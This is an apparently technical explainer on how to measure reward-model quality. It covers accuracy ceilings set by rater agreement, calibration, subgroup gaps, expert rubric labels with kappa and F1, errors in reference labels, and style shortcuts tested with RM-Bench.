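Usually the developer knows only the average agreement, A, over the whole test set. The curve that gives m for each a rises from 50 per cent to 100 per cent and bends downward. A curve of that shape lies on or above the straight line between its ends, where m equals a, so the ceiling is at least A. The average of such a curve is also never greater than its value at the average, so the ceiling is at most the formula's value at A:

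A ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + sqrt(2A − 1))/2.

| Agreement between two raters | Best possible accuracy against one rater |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60% to 72% |
| 65% | 65% to 77% |
| 73% | 73% to 84% |
| 80% | 80% to 89% |
| 90% | 90% to 95% |

When raters agree 73 per cent of the time, the ceiling can be as high as 84 per cent, if every pair splits them 84 to 16, or as low as 73 per cent, if they are unanimous on 46 per cent of pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

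A fourth rater would help to tell these cases apart, since about 11 per cent of pairs would split two against two in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. A third rater would not help, because with two possible answers the share of pairs on which three raters are unanimous depends only on A, and is 59.5 per cent in both cases. A company that collects three votes per pair should therefore add a fourth for a few hundred pairs.

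When every pair splits raters 84 to 16, scoring against the majority vote of three raters rather than a single vote raises the accuracy ceiling to about 93 per cent. When raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the ceiling stays at 73 per cent. Accuracy measured against majority votes is therefore not comparable with accuracy measured against single votes.

Estimating the ceiling directly from the votes is also a mistake, because the majority's average share of the votes can overstate it. If three raters toss coins to judge each pair, the majority will hold 75 per cent of the votes on average, although the true ceiling is 50 per cent. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies emotion labels, avoids this by estimating the ceiling from one half of the raters and testing the model on the other half. If a model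 beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper treats the result as a warning of leaked labels or a faulty estimate, not as superhuman performance.

Some calculations assume one end of the range without evidence. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning in which raters had three options, assumes that every item has one true answer and that raters miss it at the same rate on every item. Under these assumptions, 71.7 per cent agreement implies a ceiling of 83.9 per cent. With two options, assuming a uniform error rate would always give the top of the range.

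Even when many models level off at about the same accuracy, a higher accuracy may still be possible. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, and all scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a related measure on which guessing scores 0.5. When they added four explicit features, such as response length and whether the answer was a refusal, the best model reached 0.84.

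### What InstructGPT's figures show

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is a good worked example despite its age because it reports both rater agreement and reward-model accuracy for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers per prompt. To test the reward model on unfamiliar raters, they divided the contractors into five groups, trained it on rankings from four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group.

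| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement among raters who supplied training data | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| Agreement among separately hired raters who supplied none | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Reward-model accuracy on raters in its training data | 72.4 ± 0.4% |
| Reward-model accuracy on raters outside it | 69.6 ± 0.9% |

One rater is a poor predictor of another because both are sometimes in the minority, and a model that always picked the more popular answer would usually do better than either. The reward model matched a rater's choice about as often as another rater would, but that does not show it had reached human level. If the agreement and accuracy figures come from similar pairs, agreement of 72.6 per cent means that the highest accuracy any model could reach is between 72.6 and 83.6 per cent. The reward model was from almost 0 to 11 points below that maximum on familiar raters, and from 3 to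 14 points below it on unfamiliar raters.

Accuracy fell by only 2.8 points on unfamiliar raters, which suggests that the reward model had mostly learned preferences the contractors shared rather than personal habits. But the unfamiliar raters came from the same team, which was not a random sample of users. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting contractors was agreement with its own researchers. This screening narrows the set of people to whom the 72.4 per cent accuracy applies, but it can't be the whole reason the raters agreed with each other, because the separately hired group took no screening test and agreed more.

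### Calibration

Accuracy depends on which answer scored higher, not on how large the difference is. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that difference into a probability that raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a developer can check whether these probabilities are right. If a reward model is calibrated, raters choose the higher-scoring answer in 80 per cent of the pairs where the model gives it an 80 per cent chance, and likewise for other probabilities.

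Suppose the reward model that got 1,500 of 2,000 pairs right produces these results:

| Probability given to favoured answer | Pairs | Average probability | Raters chose it | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 55% | 51% | 53% |
| 60–70% | 200 | 65% | 58% | 59% |
| 70–80% | 300 | 75% | 66% | 66% |
| 80–90% | 400 | 85% | 73% | 74% |
| 90–100% | 900 | 96% | 88% | 87% |

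The model is overconfident in every row. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the third and fourth columns weighted by the number of pairs, is about 8.5 points. Part of any such figure is due to chance. For example, the first row's gap of 4 points is within the margin of error because the row has only 200 pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts each pair in both directions so that the result does not depend on which answer comes first in the file.

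In the last column, the developer has divided every score by 1.65. The calibration error falls to about 1 point, while accuracy stays at exactly 75 per cent because the order of the scores doesn't change. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, found the same with real raters. Fitting a separate scale to each person improved predictions of their numerical ratings by 8.6 per cent but did not change pairwise accuracy.

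Uniform overconfidence is easy to fix. In reinforcement learning, dividing all scores by 1.65 has the same effect as multiplying the penalty β by 1.65, and developers tune β anyway. Uneven overconfidence is more serious. If the model's score gaps are too large for medical answers but not for code, no single β suits both. Calibration is therefore worth checking by domain. It could also help to predict regret, the true reward lost by optimising the proxy, where accuracy alone cannot.

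Accurate reward models tend to be well calibrated, but not always. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured how well reward models predicted the best of four answers on RewardBench 2. Calibration tracked accuracy most closely in Focus and Safety, and least in Math and precise instruction following. The paper suggests that a model's confidence is a poor guide in Math because a small mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

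### What an average hides

A reward model can do badly on a small domain with almost no effect on its overall accuracy. Extraction tasks, such as pulling names out of a document, made up 1.9 per cent of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data. If a model that scores 75 per cent elsewhere did no better than chance on those, its overall accuracy would fall by less than half a point. A random sample of 2,000 pairs would not reveal the problem, because only about 38 would be extraction tasks and the margin of error on those would be about 14 points. The developer has to collect extra pairs from small domains that matter and report accuracy on them separately.

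The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. Suppose 90 per cent of votes come from a group whose choices the model predicts with 78 per cent accuracy, and the rest come from a group whose choices it predicts with 48 per cent accuracy. Overall accuracy is then 75 per cent, although accuracy for the smaller group is slightly below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Real differences can be nearly as large. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, tested a general-purpose reward model on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rate chatbot answers to their own prompts. Average accuracy across seven countries was 58.6 per cent, but it was 64.1 per cent for South African raters and 51.6 per cent, barely above guessing, for Mexican raters. After further training on Mexican ratings, the model reached 60.9 per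 cent on other Mexican raters, so a good part of what it had missed was predictable. Disagreement among Mexican raters, which would limit the accuracy any model could reach, therefore doesn't fully explain the low initial score. The same procedure lowered accuracy for South Africans from 64.1 to 61.8 per cent.

Differences between groups are hard to explain even when they are large. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model on 25 random subsets of Community Alignment, a dataset with several raters per prompt, to compare its predictions for each pair with and without that pair in the training data. The model performed much worse on unseen pairs for raters with no more than secondary education. Their English and topics were similar to everyone else's, but almost all of them were recruited in a second wave, so the cause could be education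 or something about how that wave was run.

Breaking results down by demographic group also misses most of the variation between individuals. Raj tested whether six traits of PRISM raters, including age, region and politics, were related to how each person used the rating scale. Only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8 per cent of the variation. A developer who has rater identifiers should therefore check how accuracy varies between individuals as well as between groups. Many developers can't do either, because little is known about who labelled most reward datasets (*Rejected Dialects*, 2025).

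### Noise or a difference in values

The ceiling calculation does not distinguish between causes of disagreement, although they need different remedies. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement into noise, which comes from causes such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, and signal, which arises when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Clearer instructions and more votes per pair reduce noise, but when people want different things, more votes only give a more precise estimate of how they split.

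*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several raters per pair, after setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39 per cent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a factor in about 40 per cent, formatting in 20 to 32 per cent, and a prompt vague enough to support two readings in about a fifth. Errors in the answers were a factor in only 14 per cent of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not mistakes by raters. However, they inferred the causes themselves, and their agreement with one another about them was moderate.

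More recent evidence suggests that these votes may not express preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had contradicted themselves. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases, had made one up on the spot in 14, and had a genuine but unsettled view in only one.

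Those 44 cases were all chosen for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common such votes are. Scores out of 100 also drift in ways that comparisons may not. Someone who scores a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude reply both times. But in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

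*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also provides some direct evidence on comparisons. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better. If the two sessions count as two interchangeable raters, the ceiling formula gives 68 to 80 per cent for a model tailored perfectly to each person. The sample is tiny, with a margin of error above 10 points, and the comparisons concerned how a chatbot should use its memory of the user, which may be an unusually unfamiliar question. Because of the inconsistency, the researchers tested reward models only on the "much better" pairs, which have cleaner labels but are also easier to judge.

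A developer can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking some raters to judge some pairs again a few weeks later. If raters match their own earlier choices no more often than they match other people's, the disagreement looks like instability. If they match their own choices 95 per cent of the time and other people's 73 per cent, they differ from one another in some lasting way. This lasting difference need not be one of values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may consistently read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, in which case the instructions need fixing. Most existing datasets can't be checked this way because, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they don't reliably record which rater cast which vote.

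The distinction matters because a standard reward model ranks answers clearly even when raters are split. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. On pairs where raters agreed, it scored its favoured answer 1.57 points higher on average. Where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was still 1.34. A policy trained on such scores learns to write answers that one side prefers. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose using several reward functions together, chosen so that the share of functions favouring an answer equals the share of raters who favour it. They also note that votes pooled without rater identities fit infinitely many mixtures of opinion, so nobody can work out from those votes which groups disagreed.

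### What a high score establishes

Suppose the company's chosen reward model reaches 80 per cent accuracy on single votes from raters who agree with one another 73 per cent of the time. This is a strong result, close to the highest accuracy possible when raters disagree this often. It supports only the prediction claim, and only for similar raters, similar prompts and answers like the starting policy's.

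For the quality claim, the raters' rate of agreement puts an upper limit on their average accuracy against the truth. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves this on the condition that one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. For a large pool of raters who agree 73 per cent of the time, the limit is about 85 per cent. Agreement sets no lower limit, because raters can share the same mistake, as those who preferred the answer about light reflected off the oceans did.

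## Using expert judgements as the reference

A rater without medical training can tell which of two answers explains a blood test more clearly, but not which one is correct about the result. When judging quality requires knowledge that ordinary raters lack, evidence for a claim about quality has to come from specialists or, for some tasks, from a program that checks the answers.

### What can serve as the reference

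The simplest reference is one specialist's choice. For example, a pharmacist reads two answers about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner and picks the better one. This is the cheapest way to use an expert, but every mistake the pharmacist makes is treated as a correct label, and the data don't show how many there are. If several specialists label the same pair and settle their differences, the developer pays at least twice as much per pair but learns how often specialists disagree.

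Experts can also write down what a good answer needs, so that someone else can do the checking. Such a rubric covers a single prompt, and each criterion is worth some points. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) pairs 5,000 health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote. For law and finance, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Both benchmarks score an answer as

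(total points of the criteria it meets) / (total positive points available),

where faults carry negative points.

Suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria: telling the user to call an ambulance (+9), telling them not to drive (+5) and suggesting that they wait until morning (−8). An answer that recommends an ambulance if the pain lasts until morning meets the first and third, so it scores 1 of 14 possible points, or 0.07. An answer that only warns against driving scores 0.36. To test a reward model, the developer can score both answers this way, treat the higher-scoring one as preferred and drop pairs with nearly equal scores. The label depends on the weights as well as the criteria. If the dangerous advice subtracted 3 points instead of 8, the first answer would score 0.43 and become the preferred one.

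Under Akyürek and colleagues' rules, each criterion should test one thing, contain all the information a grader needs, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer meets it. No two criteria should penalise the same mistake. Independent experts later reviewed the criteria and endorsed 93.9 per cent. The median rubric has 16 or 17 criteria, so another expert would reject about one per task.

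For some tasks a program can do the checking. Unit tests run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. They never tire and give the same verdict every time, but they only cover the inputs that someone thought to include. A sorting function that crashes on an empty list will pass any set of tests without an empty list. Even so, a developer should use such checks wherever they fit and save the experts for everything else. (The "gold" reward models in simulations are a different thing, since they involve no experts.)

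### A labelling protocol

A sound protocol is to write the criteria, collect independent labels from the experts, reconcile the disputed ones, and report how often the experts agreed before reconciliation. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) followed these steps in adapting 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan.

They first discussed a few trial cases, used those discussions to write guidelines for the physicians, and left the trial cases out of the finished benchmark. Such trials expose vague instructions while they are still easy to fix. For a reward model, the guidelines should state which answer counts as better when two qualities conflict, such as completeness and brevity.

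Two physicians who had not prepared a case then judged separately whether a language model's response met each criterion. They also reviewed the criteria without knowing whether a specialist or a language model had written them. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics saw neither one another's verdicts nor those of the automated grader under test. Experts whose judgements are used to validate a reward model should likewise not see its scores.

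The next step is to reconcile the experts' disagreements. A group centred on the physician authors did this in Hisada and colleagues' project, and a fourth physician did it for the clinical reasoning benchmark. The developer should keep the original labels, because the reconciled ones no longer show which cases were hard.

Reports should give the rate at which experts agreed before any discussion. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80 per cent on the easiest, and 95 per cent on those they had discussed. The last figure reflects the discussion more than the task, since people who talk a case through may converge on the truth or on the view of the most confident person.

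To save time, the physicians in the Japanese project graded responses in the same sitting as they reviewed the criteria. The reference labels therefore come from people who were still revising the rubric, whereas ideally a separate panel would have applied a finished one.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement looks high when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two physicians who each mark a random 95 per cent of criteria as met will agree on about 90 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

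κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own overall share of each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose two physicians judge whether 100 answers meet a criterion:

| | Physician B: met | Physician B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
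| Physician A: met | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Physician A: not met | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 75 answers. By chance, both would say "met" 27.5 per cent of the time (0.50 × 0.55) and both would say "not met" 22.5 per cent of the time (0.50 × 0.45), so p_e is 50 per cent. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.5. The physicians who graded responses for Hisada and colleagues agreed about as often, on 75.6 per cent of 911 shared judgements, with a kappa of 0.51.

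The same physicians' review of the criteria shows how far the two measures can differ. The physicians agreed on 93.7 per cent of 1,020 criteria, yet kappa was close to zero. Both passed 955 criteria and at least one objected to each of the other 65, but both objected to only about one of these. Two reviewers who each objected to a random 3 per cent would have agreed just as often. Hisada and colleagues sensibly treat the result as a sign that the criteria were sound, not as proof that the reviewers were reliable.

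When pairwise preferences are collected with the two answers in random order, each position wins about half the time, so p_e is close to 50 per cent and kappa is about 2p_o − 1. Agreement of 77 per cent therefore means a kappa of about 0.54. The formula for the accuracy ceiling takes the square root of the same quantity, 2p_o − 1.

A similar rate of agreement can mean much less when the verdicts are "met" or "not met". In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether responses met HealthBench criteria. The physicians were unanimous in 77.5 per cent of cases. But 77 per cent of all verdicts were "met", so they would agree about 65 per cent of the time by chance. If every case had exactly two graders, the median number, kappa would be only about 0.36.

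Studies of rubric graders often report macro F1 instead. For each verdict, F1 is

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the cases in which grader and reference both give that verdict, FP those in which only the grader does, and FN those in which only the reference does. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two values. In the example above it is 0.749. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, giving both verdicts equal weight makes the measure less sensitive than raw agreement to an imbalance between them. On the HealthBench judgements, a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77 per cent of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.435.

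### How closely experts agree, and whether models match them

Stiennon and colleagues treated their own judgement as the reference because they had defined the task as writing summaries that they judged to be good. Their hired labellers agreed with them 77 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 2 points, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 4. The 4-point gap is within the margin of error, so it is not evidence that labellers predicted a researcher's choices better than other researchers did. Since the two rates were similar, training the labellers seems to have worked, and most of the remaining disagreement seems to have come from the difficulty of the comparisons. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent on the part of the training data where this was possible.

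More recent projects have tested whether a language model can apply an expert's rubric as reliably as another expert. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. The two experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.589. The average kappa between model and expert was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. By this measure, the best model graders were about as reliable as a second expert.

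In the same exercise, the experts' macro F1 was 0.813, higher than GPT-4.1's 0.802, but it is inconsistent with their kappa of 0.589. With two possible verdicts, macro F1 can't exceed (1 + κ)/2, a limit it reaches when both graders say "met" equally often. The experts' macro F1 should therefore be at most 0.795. The models' scores are within the limit. Either the two expert figures were not computed from the same judgements in the same way, or one of them is wrong. If 0.813 is right, the experts' kappa was about 0.63 or more, and they agreed with each other slightly better than any model agreed with them.

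In HealthBench, a much larger check, two to five physicians judged each of 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, OpenAI reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for its grader, GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) tests a newer model on the same judgements and scores each physician against the others who judged the same case.

| Check | Measure | Experts with one another | Best model grader reported |
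|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, law and finance | Kappa | 0.589 | 0.605 |
| Akyürek and colleagues, law and finance | Macro F1 | 0.813 | 0.802 |
| *MeditronFO*, HealthBench judgements | Macro F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| Hisada and colleagues, health in Japan | Macro F1 | 0.756 | 0.851, against reconciled labels |

As with InstructGPT's raters, beating individual experts in such a table doesn't show better judgement than theirs, because always giving the most common verdict would usually be enough to beat them. The experts have also done the harder part by writing the criteria, since knowing that a filing deadline matters is much harder than checking whether an answer mentions it.

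The last row exaggerates the models' lead for another reason. It compares the physicians with each other but the models with the reconciled labels, which are less noisy. If the reconciliation kept the agreed judgements and adopted one physician's verdict on each disputed one, the physicians matched the final labels 87.8 per cent of the time on average (75.6 plus half of the remaining 24.4). That comparison favours the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the labels. The clinical reasoning benchmark avoids both problems by testing each physician against a reference built from the other two, with the fourth physician breaking ties.

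Good average agreement also doesn't make graders interchangeable. The grader in *MeditronFO* gave the model gpt-oss-120b a score 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's grader did on one part of HealthBench, but gave it higher scores on the full set and its hard subset. A developer who labels pairs with a rubric and a model grader should use the same grader throughout.

### Agreement among model judges

Some benchmarks have no expert labels on the responses. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built LegalRewardBench from 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. Four language models answered each question from retrieved passages, some of which lacked the necessary evidence. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each of the 2,400 responses in up to four respects: whether it answered or declined, whether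 the passages supported it, whether it was correct, and whether it was complete. A fixed rule turned these labels into 1,220 preference pairs.

To test the labels, the researchers had three more models repeat the work. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's to more than two raters:

| What the models judged | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the response answered or declined | 99.9% | 0.998 |
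| Whether the passages supported it | 84.3% | 0.379 |
| Whether it was correct | 94.2% | 0.771 |
| Whether it was complete | 91.5% | 0.722 |

When they rebuilt the preference pairs from the new labels, 91.7 per cent kept the same winner and only 1.2 per cent reversed. The overall agreement is high largely because 957 of the pairs depend on whether a response answered or declined, which takes little legal expertise to judge. Of those pairs, 99.8 per cent kept the same winner. The remaining 263 pairs depend on support, correctness or completeness, and the published totals imply that only about 62 per cent of these kept the same winner, while most of the rest became ties. The test portion has just 18 pairs of this kind.

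Even perfect agreement among the model judges would not show that a lawyer would agree with them, because models with similar training data can misread a statute in the same way. The judges had an expert's reference answer when they assessed correctness, which reduces this risk. But Franzone and colleagues say that agreement among models does not replace validation by legal experts. Lawyers could start by checking the 263 harder pairs, about a fifth of the full set.

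*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) could measure both agreement and accuracy because experts had already labelled its 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine. Three models labelled each item, read one another's reasons and labelled it again, for up to two rounds. Their agreement rose to nearly perfect on all five datasets. Accuracy rose too, but it often stayed below what the group would have reached by adopting the correct label whenever any model had initially proposed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether right or wrong, while the other models changed theirs more readily, though not always to the correct one. These models are now old, and current ones may label more accurately, but the experiment still shows that discussion can produce agreement faster than it removes errors.

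### When the reference is wrong

Suppose a reward model picks the truly better answer on 90 per cent of pairs, and the expert labels are wrong on 8 per cent. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model matches the label when both are right (0.90 × 0.92, or 82.8 per cent of pairs) and when both are wrong (0.10 × 0.08, or 0.8 per cent). The measured accuracy is therefore 83.6 per cent, 6.4 points below the true figure.

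Errors are often not independent. A misleading answer can fool the expert and the reward model alike, and a model trained on experts' labels can learn their mistakes. With two answers to choose from, a model and an expert who are both wrong have picked the same answer, so the test counts the pair as a success. If the model is wrong on a share q of pairs, the labels on a share e, and both on a share s, then

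measured accuracy = 1 − q − e + 2s.

| Share of the experts' mistakes that the model repeats | Pairs on which both are wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82.0% |
| 10%, as expected if errors are independent | 0.8% | 83.6% |
| Half | 4% | 90.0% |
| All | 8% | 98.0% |

The model's true accuracy is 90 per cent in every row. A developer who knows the error rate of the labels but not the overlap can conclude only that true accuracy lies within 8 points of the measured figure.

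Overlap between a reward model's errors and the experts' can also reverse a ranking. A second model that is truly right on only 86 per cent of pairs but repeats three-quarters of the experts' mistakes scores 90 per cent, while the better model, with independent errors, scores 83.6. This is most likely when the same experts, or others trained in the same way, labelled both the training data and the test set. Holding out whole raters helps less here than it does with ordinary comparisons, because it does not remove errors common to the whole profession.

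A developer who gets a surprising score will naturally re-examine the pairs on which the reward model and the experts disagree. This review finds real labelling errors but biases the result, because nobody looks again at the pairs on which both were wrong. In the row where the model repeats half of the experts' mistakes, a perfect review of the disagreements would raise its score from 90 to 94 per cent, while its true accuracy stayed at 90. The developer should also send the reviewers a random sample of the pairs on which the model and the experts agreed, without telling them which pairs are which.

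A second panel can help estimate the error rate of the labels. Two panels that each err independently on 8 per cent of pairs would agree on about 85 per cent. If they agree on 95 per cent, either both have error rates below 8 per cent or they make some of the same mistakes.

### Whether experts are worth the cost

Expert samples are small because experts are expensive. Hisada and colleagues budgeted about 80 physician-hours for 80 cases and paid around 860,000 yen, allowing each reviewer 15 minutes to check one case and grade one response. At that pace, two specialists judging both answers in 300 pairs would need a total of 300 hours, before any reconciliation. An accuracy of 80 per cent on 300 pairs has a margin of error of 4.5 points. Ten thousand votes from ordinary raters would reduce it to 0.8 points, but would measure agreement with those raters rather than medical or legal correctness.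 For medical and legal questions, the 300 expert pairs are a better use of money, as long as they aren't used to distinguish between reward models that are 2 points apart.

Small samples can also make a test too easy to pass. The clinical reasoning benchmark validates its automated grader on 159 items, all with responses from one model. The grader passes if the 95 per cent confidence interval of its macro F1 includes the physicians' average, or if its macro F1 reaches the physicians' lower quartile. A smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the grader more likely to meet the first condition. It would be safer to set the lowest acceptable score in advance and require the whole interval to lie above it.

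Disagreement among experts is a more serious objection, because it raises doubt about whether a correct label exists. Borgohain and Mariathas studied this disagreement in HealthBench and found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others did not make their reward model more accurate. Replacing a few experts is therefore unlikely to help much.

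Fuller prompts, such as those that give the patient's age and current medicines, may help more because they leave less for the experts to assume. In HealthBench, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. The gain would be limited, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was specific to individual cases. Where experts still differ after seeing all the relevant facts, the developer should record the split or drop the pair, because forcing a single label would count a difference of opinion as an error by the reward model.

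An expert rubric can also be right in one country and wrong in another, as Hisada and colleagues found with a question about acute chest pain that came from Brazil. The original rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the Japanese user to call 119 for an ambulance, and its response scored 0.51 under a plain translation of that rubric and 0.84 under a localised version. Of 54 responses from 18 models, none met the translated criterion on emergency calls and 48 met the localised one. The overall model ranking changed little between the two versions, so a developer who looked only at rankings would have missed the problem.

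Finally, experts make mistakes that other experts overlook, and answers optimised to persuade can mislead them too. More than a third of the faults that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control were already in HealthBench's original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for advising the user to stop a medicine, because several physicians had contributed criteria and nobody had reconciled them. A rubric also can't penalise an error its writers did not foresee, so an answer may lose no points for inventing a drug interaction. Some experts should therefore read whole answers without a rubric and note any errors.

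## Testing whether the reward model is right for the right reasons

Suppose the longer answer wins 65 per cent of a company's comparisons. A scorer that only counts words will reach 65 per cent accuracy on the held-out set. The held-out test can't reveal that this scorer ignores content, because length predicts the winner equally well in the training and test comparisons. Collecting more of the same comparisons would only narrow the margin of error around 65 per cent.

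A shortcut is a feature that predicts which answer is preferred without making that answer better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found a likely shortcut in the training data for the Skywork reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was formatted as a list, it was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. The paper attributes these preferences to human annotators. But another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled most of the original collection, so a preference for lists may have passed from ArmoRM to the Skywork models.

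### Trivial baselines

The easiest check is for the company to compute the accuracy of simple rules, such as always picking the longer answer, the one with more list items, or the one that doesn't refuse. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five such features: length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text.

Several weak rules can be strong in combination. Oprea and Bâra found that single features had weak effects on the HH-RLHF comparisons but that their interactions mattered. The company should therefore also fit a small logistic regression to the differences in all these features, including interactions, and score it on the held-out pairs. Another useful baseline is the reward model's accuracy when each prompt is replaced with an unrelated one. If accuracy hardly falls, the scores depend little on the prompt.

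A reward model with 75 per cent accuracy is 25 points better than guessing but only 10 points better than the word counter. Even that comparison doesn't show how much the model relies on length. Two models can have the same overall accuracy and differ greatly once the results are split by which answer won:

| Held-out pairs | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters preferred the longer answer | 1,300 | 90% | 75% |
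| Raters preferred the shorter answer | 700 | 47% | 75% |
| All | 2,000 | 75% | 75% |

Model A does no better than guessing when raters preferred the shorter answer. This is a warning sign but not proof of a fault, because if two answers are equally good and most raters prefer longer ones, the best prediction is always the longer answer. A cleaner test needs pairs whose labels don't depend on taste.

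### Pairs in which style favours the wrong answer

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built such a test, *RM-Bench*. Its 1,327 items cover chat, safety, mathematics and programming, and each has a right answer and a wrong one. In chat, the wrong answer is a copy of the right one with a factual error inserted, and people checked these errors. In mathematics and programming, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and automatic checks identified a right attempt and a wrong one.

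GPT-4o then produced three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. In chat, the short versions average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the formatted ones more than 400. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs per item. The styles match in three pairs, the right answer has the more elaborate style in three, and the wrong answer does in the other three.

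In one example, a reward model gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a vague closing phrase to the false sentence raised the score to 4.66.

| Reward model | Style favours right answer | Same style | Style favours wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
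| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork's model had the best average score of nearly 40 models, yet it did slightly worse than guessing on pairs where style favoured the wrong answer. In mathematics, its accuracy on those pairs was 28.4 per cent. A rough estimate from its overall accuracies is that a more elaborate style raised the log odds of the model preferring an answer by about 1.1, while being correct raised them by about 1.0.

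The last two models have nearly identical averages, but BTRM favours elaborate answers and SOLAR favours plain ones. SOLAR has the highest accuracy in the hard column partly because of this preference for plain answers. The company should therefore look at the gap between the first and third columns, which is small when style has little influence. It should also look at the same-style column, which measures how well the model judges content.

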